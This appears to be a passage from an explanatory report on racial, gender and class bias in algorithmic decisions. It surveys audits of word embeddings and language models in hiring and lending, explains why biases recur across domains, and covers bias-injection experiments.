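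Words that people use in similar contexts have lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity. To find out whether a word w is closer to one set of words, A, than to another, B, the researchers calculated

s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a and b stand for the words in each set. If "engineer" had an average cosine of 0.30 with male words and 0.20 with female words, its score would be 0.10 towards men.

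They then compared whole groups of words, measuring each gap in standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Men's names were closer than women's names to career words relative to family words, by 1.81. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words, by 1.41. The racial gap was 1.50 with names from a field experiment in which employers offered 50% more interviews to applicants with white-sounding names.

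Some of these associations accurately reflect an unequal labour market. Across 50 US occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of the jobs. But *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that embeddings matched people's stereotypes about occupations more closely than women's real share of the jobs.

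Caliskan and colleagues warned that résumé screening software could absorb the same stereotypes. Their results don't show that it would, because they measured associations between words rather than hiring decisions.

### Dialect, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested complete language models for racial bias without mentioning race. They compared tweets in African American English with tweets in standard American English, some of which were exact translations, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a prompt like "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability of words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models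 have since superseded.

The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. The strongest links included cook, soldier and guard, and the weakest included professor, psychologist and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose "convicted" over "acquitted" for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones.

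These figures are evidence of an association, not a forecast of conviction rates, because no court would judge someone on a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues present evidence that neither a general penalty for dialects nor one for non-standard English can explain the results.

They also compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human preferences, with GPT-3.5, which was. They rated the adjectives each model produced on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt asked directly about African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when it just quoted the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognize and remove open racism but have no measures against the covert kind.

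The preference stage might also add bias. Developers often train a reward model to stand in for the human raters, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language in reward models.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, added invented names to 554 publicly available résumés. They used three text-search models, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, to convert each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. For each of 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, they selected the closest 10% of résumés.

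White names did significantly better than Black names in 85.1% of tests and worse in 8.6%. Men's names did better than women's in 51.9% of tests and worse in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

However, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names, because the researchers wanted to mirror the US population. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the penalty seems to fall on rare names. It would still hurt Black applicants, whose names would often be rarer in a real applicant pool, but it might also hurt a White applicant with an unusual name.

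Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and interview transcripts. They made eight versions of each, changing the name, pronouns and other signs of identity to suggest a man or woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

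Women received moderately higher ratings than men. Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants generally received moderately higher ratings than White ones, though the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. In tests with GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

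In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a larger test that also included newer models. They gave 14 models pairs of identical profiles for real entry-level job adverts and asked whether to call each applicant. In the 24,024 pairs with one Black and one White name, GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of these pairs. The table gives this gap and the equivalent gender gap, in percentage points, for five of the models.

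| Model | Gap in favour of White names | Gap in favour of men's names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.01 points in favour of Black names in Llama-3.1-8B and 5.80 points in favour of women's names in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap. By comparison, a field experiment that Gao and colleagues cite found that large US employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

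Favouring Black or female applicants also treats equally qualified people unequally, and Gao and colleagues object to bias in either direction. They describe a reversal of the bias between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5, which favoured women and minority applicants.

### Mortgages

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, one for every combination of the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

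The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for identical white applicants, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Raising the credit score by 61 points increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so being Black had about the same effect on approval as a credit score 120 points lower. The approval gap was wider for weaker applications, reaching 13.3 percentage points at a credit score of about 654.

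Lenders can't legally use race this way, so the researchers also tested less direct signals of race. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Moving the applicant from the city with the smallest Black population share in a state to the city with the largest raised rates by 0.06 points but had no significant effect on approvals.

The researchers repeated the test with stated race on Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, two sizes of Llama 3, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and an earlier GPT-4. All eight models, including the one tested first, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. The Llama models approved almost everyone, so their approval rates could hardly differ by race. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of Black applicants, compared with nearly all white applicants. Among those usable answers, it approved Black applicants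 9.8 percentage points less often. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in slides with the same title, tested whether the models were picking up a real difference in risk by checking 1,000 loans whose later repayment they could observe. Black and white borrowers fell behind at similar rates. When the prompt revealed race, GPT-4 Turbo still recommended interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and loan sizes relative to the property's value. When the prompt omitted race, the gap was about 0.06 points and not significant.

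This is fairly good evidence that the penalty was not an accurate forecast, but it isn't conclusive. The true difference in late payment could be anywhere from about 7 points lower for Black borrowers to 9 points higher. The data also cover only loans that lenders had approved, so they don't show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Why the tests point in different directions

The direction of a model's racial bias can depend on the task. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage test, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet both treated Black applicants worse. Gaebler and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet and the same version of GPT-4 in a test where models generally rated minority teachers higher. The training text may contain different associations about race in lending and in teaching, or later training may have focused on hiring.

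Models' bias also depends on how a text signals race. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given short biographies that differed only in the name, the models called Black people hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than White people. In a test using self-introductions that differed only in dialect, they called the writers hireable 30.5 percentage points less often if they used African American English. Both differences were in the same direction for all 19 models.

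Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for. Anyone can swap two names and compare the scores, much as Collier did at St George's, but fewer people think of swapping dialects. Such selective correction would explain why Black names raised hireability but lowered ratings for self-discipline and warmth, and would also fit the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. Neither Törnberg nor Gao and colleagues observed the later training, so this remains a hypothesis.

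Formality may also help explain the gap between names and dialect. Changing the dialect alters every sentence rather than just a name, and a model may treat the result as too informal for a job application. The hireability result also comes from only 15 pairs of introductions. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of dialect features strengthened the stereotypes, so the size of the gap probably depends on how heavily the researcher used them.

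The wording of the prompt can also change the result. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the racial gap in mortgage approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, an instruction to follow the EEOC's guidelines barely changed the pattern. Bowen and colleagues tested the mortgage instructions only with prompts that stated the applicant's race, which is easier to disregard than a dialect.

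According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), dialect bias grows when a model compares texts instead of judging them separately. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job adverts from 1 to 10. When the adverts used subtly exclusionary language, models playing Black job seekers gave the lowest scores, with almost no difference between men and women.

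The choice of comparison can hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had no name. A test that compared only Black names with White ones could have missed this.

### Clues about class

Changing the city in the mortgage test is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of an address. It can't separate race from class, because cities with large Black populations may also be poorer. Income, debts and property value stayed the same in each comparison, so the applicant's recorded finances don't explain the higher rate.

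Language models can also link names to class. In Törnberg's test of otherwise identical biographies, 18 of 19 models were more likely to describe people with Hispanic names as poor, by 2.2 percentage points on average. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested linked African American English mostly to jobs that didn't require a degree, an association with class as well as race.

A résumé may also reveal class through the applicant's school or hobbies. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. That made comparisons across race and gender cleaner but removed a clue about class that a real employer's model would have.

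### Training the model further on a firm's records

A firm can fine-tune a general model, which means continuing its training, on data about the firm's own past applicants or borrowers. The firm then has to choose a label, so the problems of proxy labels and selective labels return, in a model that already has associations from pretraining.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model starts with a penalty of 6 percentage points against a group, and that this starting point carries as much weight as 500 of the firm's records. After n records, the penalty is

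(500 × 6 + n × g) / (500 + n)

where g is the penalty that the firm's records alone would teach. If 1,500 records contain no gap, the penalty falls to 1.5 points. If they record a prejudiced manager's decisions and would teach a penalty of 10 points, it rises to 9. If they record only how well that manager's hires performed, bias reversal could even make g negative.

Real training doesn't work as a simple average. In particular, training on a firm's records can correct only the associations they contain evidence about. If hardly any past applicants wrote in African American English, this training could remove a penalty attached to names but leave the one attached to dialect almost unchanged.

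Wilson and Caliskan's results show that further training can shift a model's preferences even when nobody intends it to. All three models they tested are further-trained versions of Mistral 7B. In the main tests, where the White names were more common, only E5 ever favoured Black names, and only GritLM ever favoured women's. SFR is E5 with additional training on general tasks such as searching and sorting text, yet it never favoured Black names in those tests. None of this training used an employer's records, so the results don't show how such records would shift a model's preferences.

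### What invented applicants can't show

A test with invented applicants isolates the effect of a name or dialect, but real applicants differ in many other ways. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from the real applications made little difference to the impact ratios. Race and gender were still fairly easy to predict from the remaining text. A model could therefore treat applicants who differ only in name identically and still favour one group because of other details in their applications.

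A gap between groups' selection rates is also hard to interpret without the rates themselves. If an employer interviews 60% of White applicants and 58% of equally qualified Black applicants, the impact ratio (the Black rate divided by the White rate) is 0.97. If it interviews 10% and 8%, the gap is still two points, but the ratio is 0.80. In Gaebler and colleagues' data on the original applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants more often received the top rating, but White applicants more often received at least the second-highest. These estimates were imprecise, but they illustrate how an employer's choice of minimum rating could change which group is selected at a higher rate.

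These tests also can't show whether a model chooses better people than a recruiter would, because the invented applicants never do the job. They leave out the staff who may overrule the model, and the researchers' prompts may differ from those that firms use. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an unmodified language model for underwriting. Even the most recent of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so an employer would need to test the model and prompt it uses, preferably on its own applicants.

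Lawsuits may provide some evidence about real applicants. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated, or that any bias came from a language model.

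## Why the same bias appears in different applications

Models that score defendants for courts often give Black people less favourable scores than white people, and so do models that score borrowers for banks. There are four main explanations. More than one can be true at once, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared social causes, such as segregation and wealth gaps | Gaps appear in the same direction in domains that share no records or software, and begin early in people's lives |
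| Records passing between domains | In the second domain, the gap comes mainly from people who have the record |
| The same errors in choosing labels and samples | Changing the label changes the gap, even with the same people and features |
| Shared vendors or models | Organizations that use the same software reject the same individuals more often than separate decisions would |

### Shared social causes

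Suppose 80% of people in group A own a car, compared with 50% in group B, whose parents earned less because employers discriminated against them. Among people with cars, 10% miss a court date and 20% leave a new job within a year. Among people without cars, the figures are 20% and 30%. Overall, 12% of group A and 15% of group B would miss a court date, while 22% of group A and 25% of group B would leave a new job within a year. A court and an employer could therefore each find, from accurate data and without sharing records, that group B's risk is three percentage points higher. The same past discrimination would cause historical bias in both applications, and on Hellman's account both decisions could compound that injustice.

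Segregation can have a similar effect, because schools, jobs, banks and police patrols all differ between neighbourhoods. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit reports to census data for the US population. It found large differences in credit scores by race, class and hometown, which emerged by age 25 and lasted through adulthood. These differences arose mainly because some groups fell behind on debts more often as young adults.

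Income and wealth accounted for at most 10–35% of the gaps between groups in falling behind on debts. Using data on people who had moved, Bakker and colleagues estimated that childhood surroundings accounted for about half of the differences in repayment between hometowns. Counties whose children grew up to repay their debts also tended to be those where children rose to higher incomes. Higher adult income explained only a small part of that connection, because growing up in such a county improved credit even for people who did not go on to earn more.

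This is good evidence that something about places affects both borrowing and work. The researchers have only suggestive evidence of what it is, and their findings are about credit and income, not courts.

### Records that pass between domains

US employers and landlords often check applicants' criminal records, and some employers and many insurers look at credit reports. One institution's records can therefore become inputs to another institution's model, bringing with them any bias in how they were produced.

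In *No Credit For Time Served?*, Aneja and Avenancio-León (2021) measured how jail and prison affect credit by linking court files from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, to the credit reports of about 100,000 defendants. Simply comparing people who had and hadn't been jailed would be misleading, because those who were jailed might already have had more money troubles. But the county assigns cases to its 37 criminal courts at random, and some judges jail more people than others.

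Suppose strict judges jail 60% of defendants and lenient judges jail 40% of similar defendants, and the strict judges' defendants later have credit scores 10 points lower on average. If the additional jailing caused the whole difference, it lowered the scores of the extra people jailed by an average of 10/0.2 = 50 points. The actual estimates were between 42 and 57 points. Incarceration also reduced the share of people with a car loan by about 25 percentage points and the share with a mortgage by about 20. Each extra year of confinement lowered the credit score by 32 points, probably because people who can't work fall behind on their debts. These estimates apply to defendants whom some judges would jail and others wouldn't, and may not hold for defendants every judge would jail.

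Black people made up 38% of the defendants in the data but only 18.9% of the county's residents, so a penalty for having been in jail affects them disproportionately. However, its effect on a group's average score may be small. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B had been in jail, and each of those people lost 50 points, the penalty would lower group B's average by only five points more than group A's. Using one domain's records in another can therefore seriously harm individuals while explaining little of the gap between groups.

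Credit records seem to have less effect on employment. Aneja and Avenancio-León cite a 2020 study by Dobbie and colleagues, which found that removing bankruptcies from people's credit reports greatly raised their credit scores but had only small effects on their employment and earnings. If employers relied heavily on credit reports, these effects on employment and earnings should have been larger.

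### From an arrest to a loan refusal

An invented example shows how several records could affect one person. Ray is 22 and lives in a heavily policed district, where officers arrest him for selling a small amount of drugs. The Seattle research on drug arrests suggests that someone who did the same across town might not have been arrested. A strict judge sends Ray to jail for four months.

After his release, Ray applies for a warehouse job. The employer checks his record and turns him down. *Sequencing Disadvantage* (Pager, Western and Sugie, 2009) reports that about two-thirds of former prisoners are still out of work a year after leaving prison. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the record, because most former prisoners are young men without a college education. A field experiment gives clearer evidence, though for a much milder record. Matched pairs of young men applied for 300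 entry-level jobs, and one man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that hadn't led to a conviction. Employers called these men back about 4 percentage points less often than their partners. A jail sentence would probably reduce Ray's chances by more.

Without steady pay, Ray doesn't take out a car loan or a second credit card, so at 27 he has a thin credit file with a single account. The evidence for this link is less direct, because the Harris County study found that people who had been incarcerated held fewer loans but didn't measure how much information their credit files contained.

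Ray now has a steady job and could afford car payments. The lender refuses him because his file contains too little to distinguish him from a riskier borrower. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are much less accurate for people with so few accounts.

The refusal may also make Ray more likely to be arrested again. Lenders often group credit scores into bands, such as 700 to 704 and 705 to 709, and treat people in the higher band as a better risk. Two people with scores of 704 and 705 may therefore receive different amounts of credit even though they are almost identical. Aneja and Avenancio-León compared people on either side of such cut-offs and found that former inmates with less access to credit were more likely to reoffend.

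All of this could happen to Ray without anyone considering his race, even if every record about him were correct. But most people with a criminal record won't go through the whole sequence. If the job refusal, the thin credit file and the loan refusal each followed from the step before in half of all cases, one person in eight would experience all three. The studies cover different places and years, so they make the sequence plausible but don't show how common it is.

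### The same choices of labels and samples

Models in different domains can go wrong in similar ways even if the domains share no records. Rearrest and medical cost are proxy labels for reoffending and medical need, and both depend partly on how police and hospitals treat people. Courts and banks both have selective labels, because they observe outcomes only for the people they release or lend to.

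The health care study by Obermeyer and colleagues fits this explanation, because changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores. The patients and their circumstances were the same, so shared social causes alone can't explain the change.

The same kind of error doesn't always hurt the same group. Medical costs understated Black patients' needs, but rearrest data probably understate the risk that Black defendants will commit robbery, relative to white defendants, at least in the states that Fogliato and colleagues studied. Selective labels can even produce bias reversal, in which a model favors the group that past decisions disfavored. Repeated design errors therefore better explain why models in different domains have similar faults than why the same people lose out.

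### Shared vendors and models

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes it as increasingly common in employment, health care, lending and criminal justice, partly because few organizations can afford to build their own systems. If a shared model underrates someone, that person may face the same mistake at every organization that uses it.

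*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that when different systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, more people will receive a bad result from all of them. For example, developers train different language models on much of the same text, so the models can learn the same word associations.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether more people are left without a job when firms share a model. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal apply to two firms that have one job each. If both firms use a model that ranks them in that order, the first firm hires Ana, the second hires Ben, and Cal is left without a job. If the second firm uses a different model that ranks Cal above Ben, it hires Cal, and Ben is left without a job. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, a shared model changes who is left without a job, but not how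 many people are.

They also argue that a shared model isn't necessarily worse for disadvantaged groups. If each available model ranked all members of some group last, using only one would ensure that a group lost out, while a mixture might give someone from every group a job. But without such extreme bias, a mixture can also leave a whole group without jobs, because each firm may happen to prefer someone else. A single model might also make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to check.

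Their argument is persuasive when the number of jobs is fixed. It applies less well to lending, where banks that share a credit score might all refuse one applicant without lending to someone else. Who loses also still matters, especially if the shared model is wrong about them.

### Four million applications and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when employers share a vendor. It covers 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, scored every application and supplied the data, but could not edit or veto the research.

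Applicants played 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of a position's applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

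The employees served as positive examples because the client had hired them and they still worked there, so the label partly recorded past hiring decisions. The games didn't directly reveal anyone's race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

Across all positions pooled together, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 0.525/0.583 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers reached a similar conclusion. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and pooling can hide large differences within individual jobs.

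Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. A model recommends 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the first job, an impact ratio of 0.67. Another model recommends 60 Black and 56 White applicants for the second job. Together, the models recommend 50% of Black applicants and 58% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.86, so the pooled figures pass even though the figures for the first job fail.

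Bommasani and colleagues tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
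|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

In the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed if every group had been recommended at the rate of the most recommended one. Gender made much less difference. Only 17 positions had adverse impact on women, and those positions received 0.6% of women's applications.

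Black applicants sent a disproportionate share of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them. One reason may be that a gap is more likely to be statistically significant when a position has many applicants, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Black people tended to choose jobs with more biased models.

Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) received none.

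If each position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the chance that four would all reject the same person would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. For ten positions, it would be about one in 6,000. The researchers then used the actual rejection rates of the positions people had applied to. More people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would predict, regardless of how many applications they had made.

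The same bias appears in different applications for two reasons. First, an applicant's game results stayed on file and counted towards any other application within 330 days. Second, employers shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two employers using the same model could receive exactly the same score twice.

When pymetrics rescored a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. In a simulation where people applied more widely among related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

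The study has important limits. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race. The researchers expect that this led them to underestimate total adverse impact, but the people who did report it may not have been typical. The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor whose games differ from résumé screening. They contain no measure of job performance, so nobody can tell whether the rejected applicants would have done well. They also don't show whom the employers hired.

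### Employers without a shared vendor

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, which they did not select for sharing a vendor. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names.

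The racial gap in employer contacts varied greatly between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On average, companies treated men and women equally, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women. A company's industry explained about half of the variation in both the racial and gender gaps. The gaps varied little with which outside provider ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

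Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed these data to find out whether the same applicants were rejected everywhere. They treated invented applicants with the same name and other main characteristics as one person. Independent decisions would have left 6.4% of those with ten applications without any contact, and the actual figure was 3.2%. Across all numbers of applications, the results did not differ significantly from those expected under independent decisions. The researchers take the contrast with the pymetrics data as a sign that the extra rejections there may be distinctive of screening by a single provider.

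The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, leaving no poor candidates for every employer to reject. Real applicants vary in suitability, and recruiters at separate firms would often agree about the weakest ones. Some of the extra rejections by pymetrics could likewise be of unsuitable applicants, but the researchers can't check this without a measure of job performance.

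### Rejecting the same people or the same group

Rejecting the same individuals repeatedly is different from rejecting one group more often than another. Suppose two firms share a model that rejects half of group A and half of group B. Anyone who applies to both firms gets the same answer twice, so both reject the same 50% of each group, and there is no gap between the groups. Now suppose the firms decide independently, but each rejects 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Then 16% of group A and 36% of group B are rejected by both. Fewer people in each group are rejected by both firms, but there is now a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups.

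The pymetrics results are evidence against a uniform racial bias across the vendor's models. Of the 772 positions tested for adverse impact on Black applicants, 82 met the standard, though some of the others may have had too few applicants to reveal a gap. The share that met it was 16.7% for computing and mathematical jobs and 3.1% for sales jobs. The vendor used the same general method for every client, so the differences may have come from the employees each client supplied as examples or from the people who applied.

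Language models provide further evidence that shared software needn't disadvantage the same groups. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open-weight models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They tested each model after pretraining and again after its developer had trained it further to produce useful answers.

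A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If every model independently rejected half of the candidates, about 1% would be excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% after pretraining and 17.3% after further training. The increase came mainly because the models agreed more about candidates' skills and experience, which may have made the models better at choosing.

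The models tended to favour Black and female candidates and disfavour older ones. After further training, they excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. Similar models can therefore share a bias. Here it mainly concerned age, and the racial preference was the opposite of the disparity in the pymetrics data. The test used short profiles and no real employers, so actual exclusion rates could be very different.

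### The lawsuit against Workday

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* may test how far a vendor is responsible when many employers use its software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

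The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, Workday asked the judge to refuse and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

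Part of the dispute is whether Workday's customers share a model. Workday says two different businesses built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, two employers could both use Workday without using the same model.

Workday also argues that applicants reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This doesn't show that the features made no difference. The reports come from people who joined the case because they believe they lost out, so they can't be used to calculate either group of employers' rejection rate for all applicants.

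## Telling the sources apart and choosing a remedy

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. Any of the sources of bias described so far could cause this gap, and a remedy that suits one source can do harm if the gap has a different cause.

Suppose the two banks from earlier, one with accurate records and one with false defaults in group B, lend only where the estimated risk is below 10%, then raise that limit to 13% for group B. The bank with false defaults had been refusing everyone in group B, whose recorded default rate was 10.4%. It will now lend to them, and their true default rate is 7.2%, the same as that of its customers in group A. The bank with accurate records will start lending to people in group B without savings, 12% of whom default.

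### Evidence for each source

A lender with a gap of this kind could look for the following evidence.

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Historical bias | An audit confirms the recorded defaults, and group B still defaults more often |
| Label bias | Staff waived late payments in group A and recorded similar ones in group B as defaults |
| Selective labels | When the lender accepts a random sample of people it would normally refuse, those from group B repay more often than the model predicted |
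| Proxy features | The weight on a feature such as postcode shrinks when the lender adds group membership to the model |
| Thin files | The gap is much smaller among applicants with equally long credit histories |
| Underrepresentation | The model becomes more accurate for group B when the lender adds more of its past borrowers |
| Amplification | The gap in approvals is much larger than the gap in recorded repayment |
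| Feedback loop | The gap widens each time the lender retrains the model, although the applicants have not changed |
| Language model associations | Decisions change when only the name or dialect in an application changes |

Most of these checks require knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and many lenders don't record that. Lenders should also check each type of loan separately, because pooled figures can hide a gap, as they did in the pymetrics data.

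Several sources of bias may be present at once, and they can interact. For example, a false default in group B does more damage if the model can tell who belongs to group B. The lender therefore can't always say how many of the 18 percentage points come from each source.

### Adding bias on purpose

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by adding a known amount of bias to a data set and measuring the effect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes such an experiment on eight combinations of data set and personal attribute. The researchers either removed some of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data or flipped some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They trained each model ten times and tested it on unaltered records.

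The main measure was the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of people with the favourable label whom the model correctly identifies. If a model identifies 60% of the men who earn over $50,000 and 52% of the women who do, the gap is 0.08. The last column of the table gives the chance that a second model, trained to guess people's group from the other features, ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 means the second model does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly.

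| Data and attribute | Original gap | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
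| Communities (violent crime), race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

The Adult data come from the 1994 US census. Removing 80% of the women barely changed the gap, but flipping 20% of women's favourable labels raised it from 0.08 to 0.21. Only about 11% of the women earned over $50,000, so the flips changed just 2% of women's labels. Removing women probably had little effect because education and hours of work predict income in much the same way for men and women, so a model can learn most of what it needs from men. With flipped labels, however, the model learns a difference between men and women that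 doesn't exist.

Underrepresentation can still matter when it is extreme. Removing every woman from the Adult data also raised the gap to 0.21.

Label bias did the most harm where other features revealed the group. In the four rows with scores above 0.9, flipping all the favourable labels widened the gap by 0.27 to 0.47. In the other four, the gap never widened by more than 0.19. When the researchers removed the most revealing features from the Adult data one at a time, flipping labels had less and less effect on the gap.

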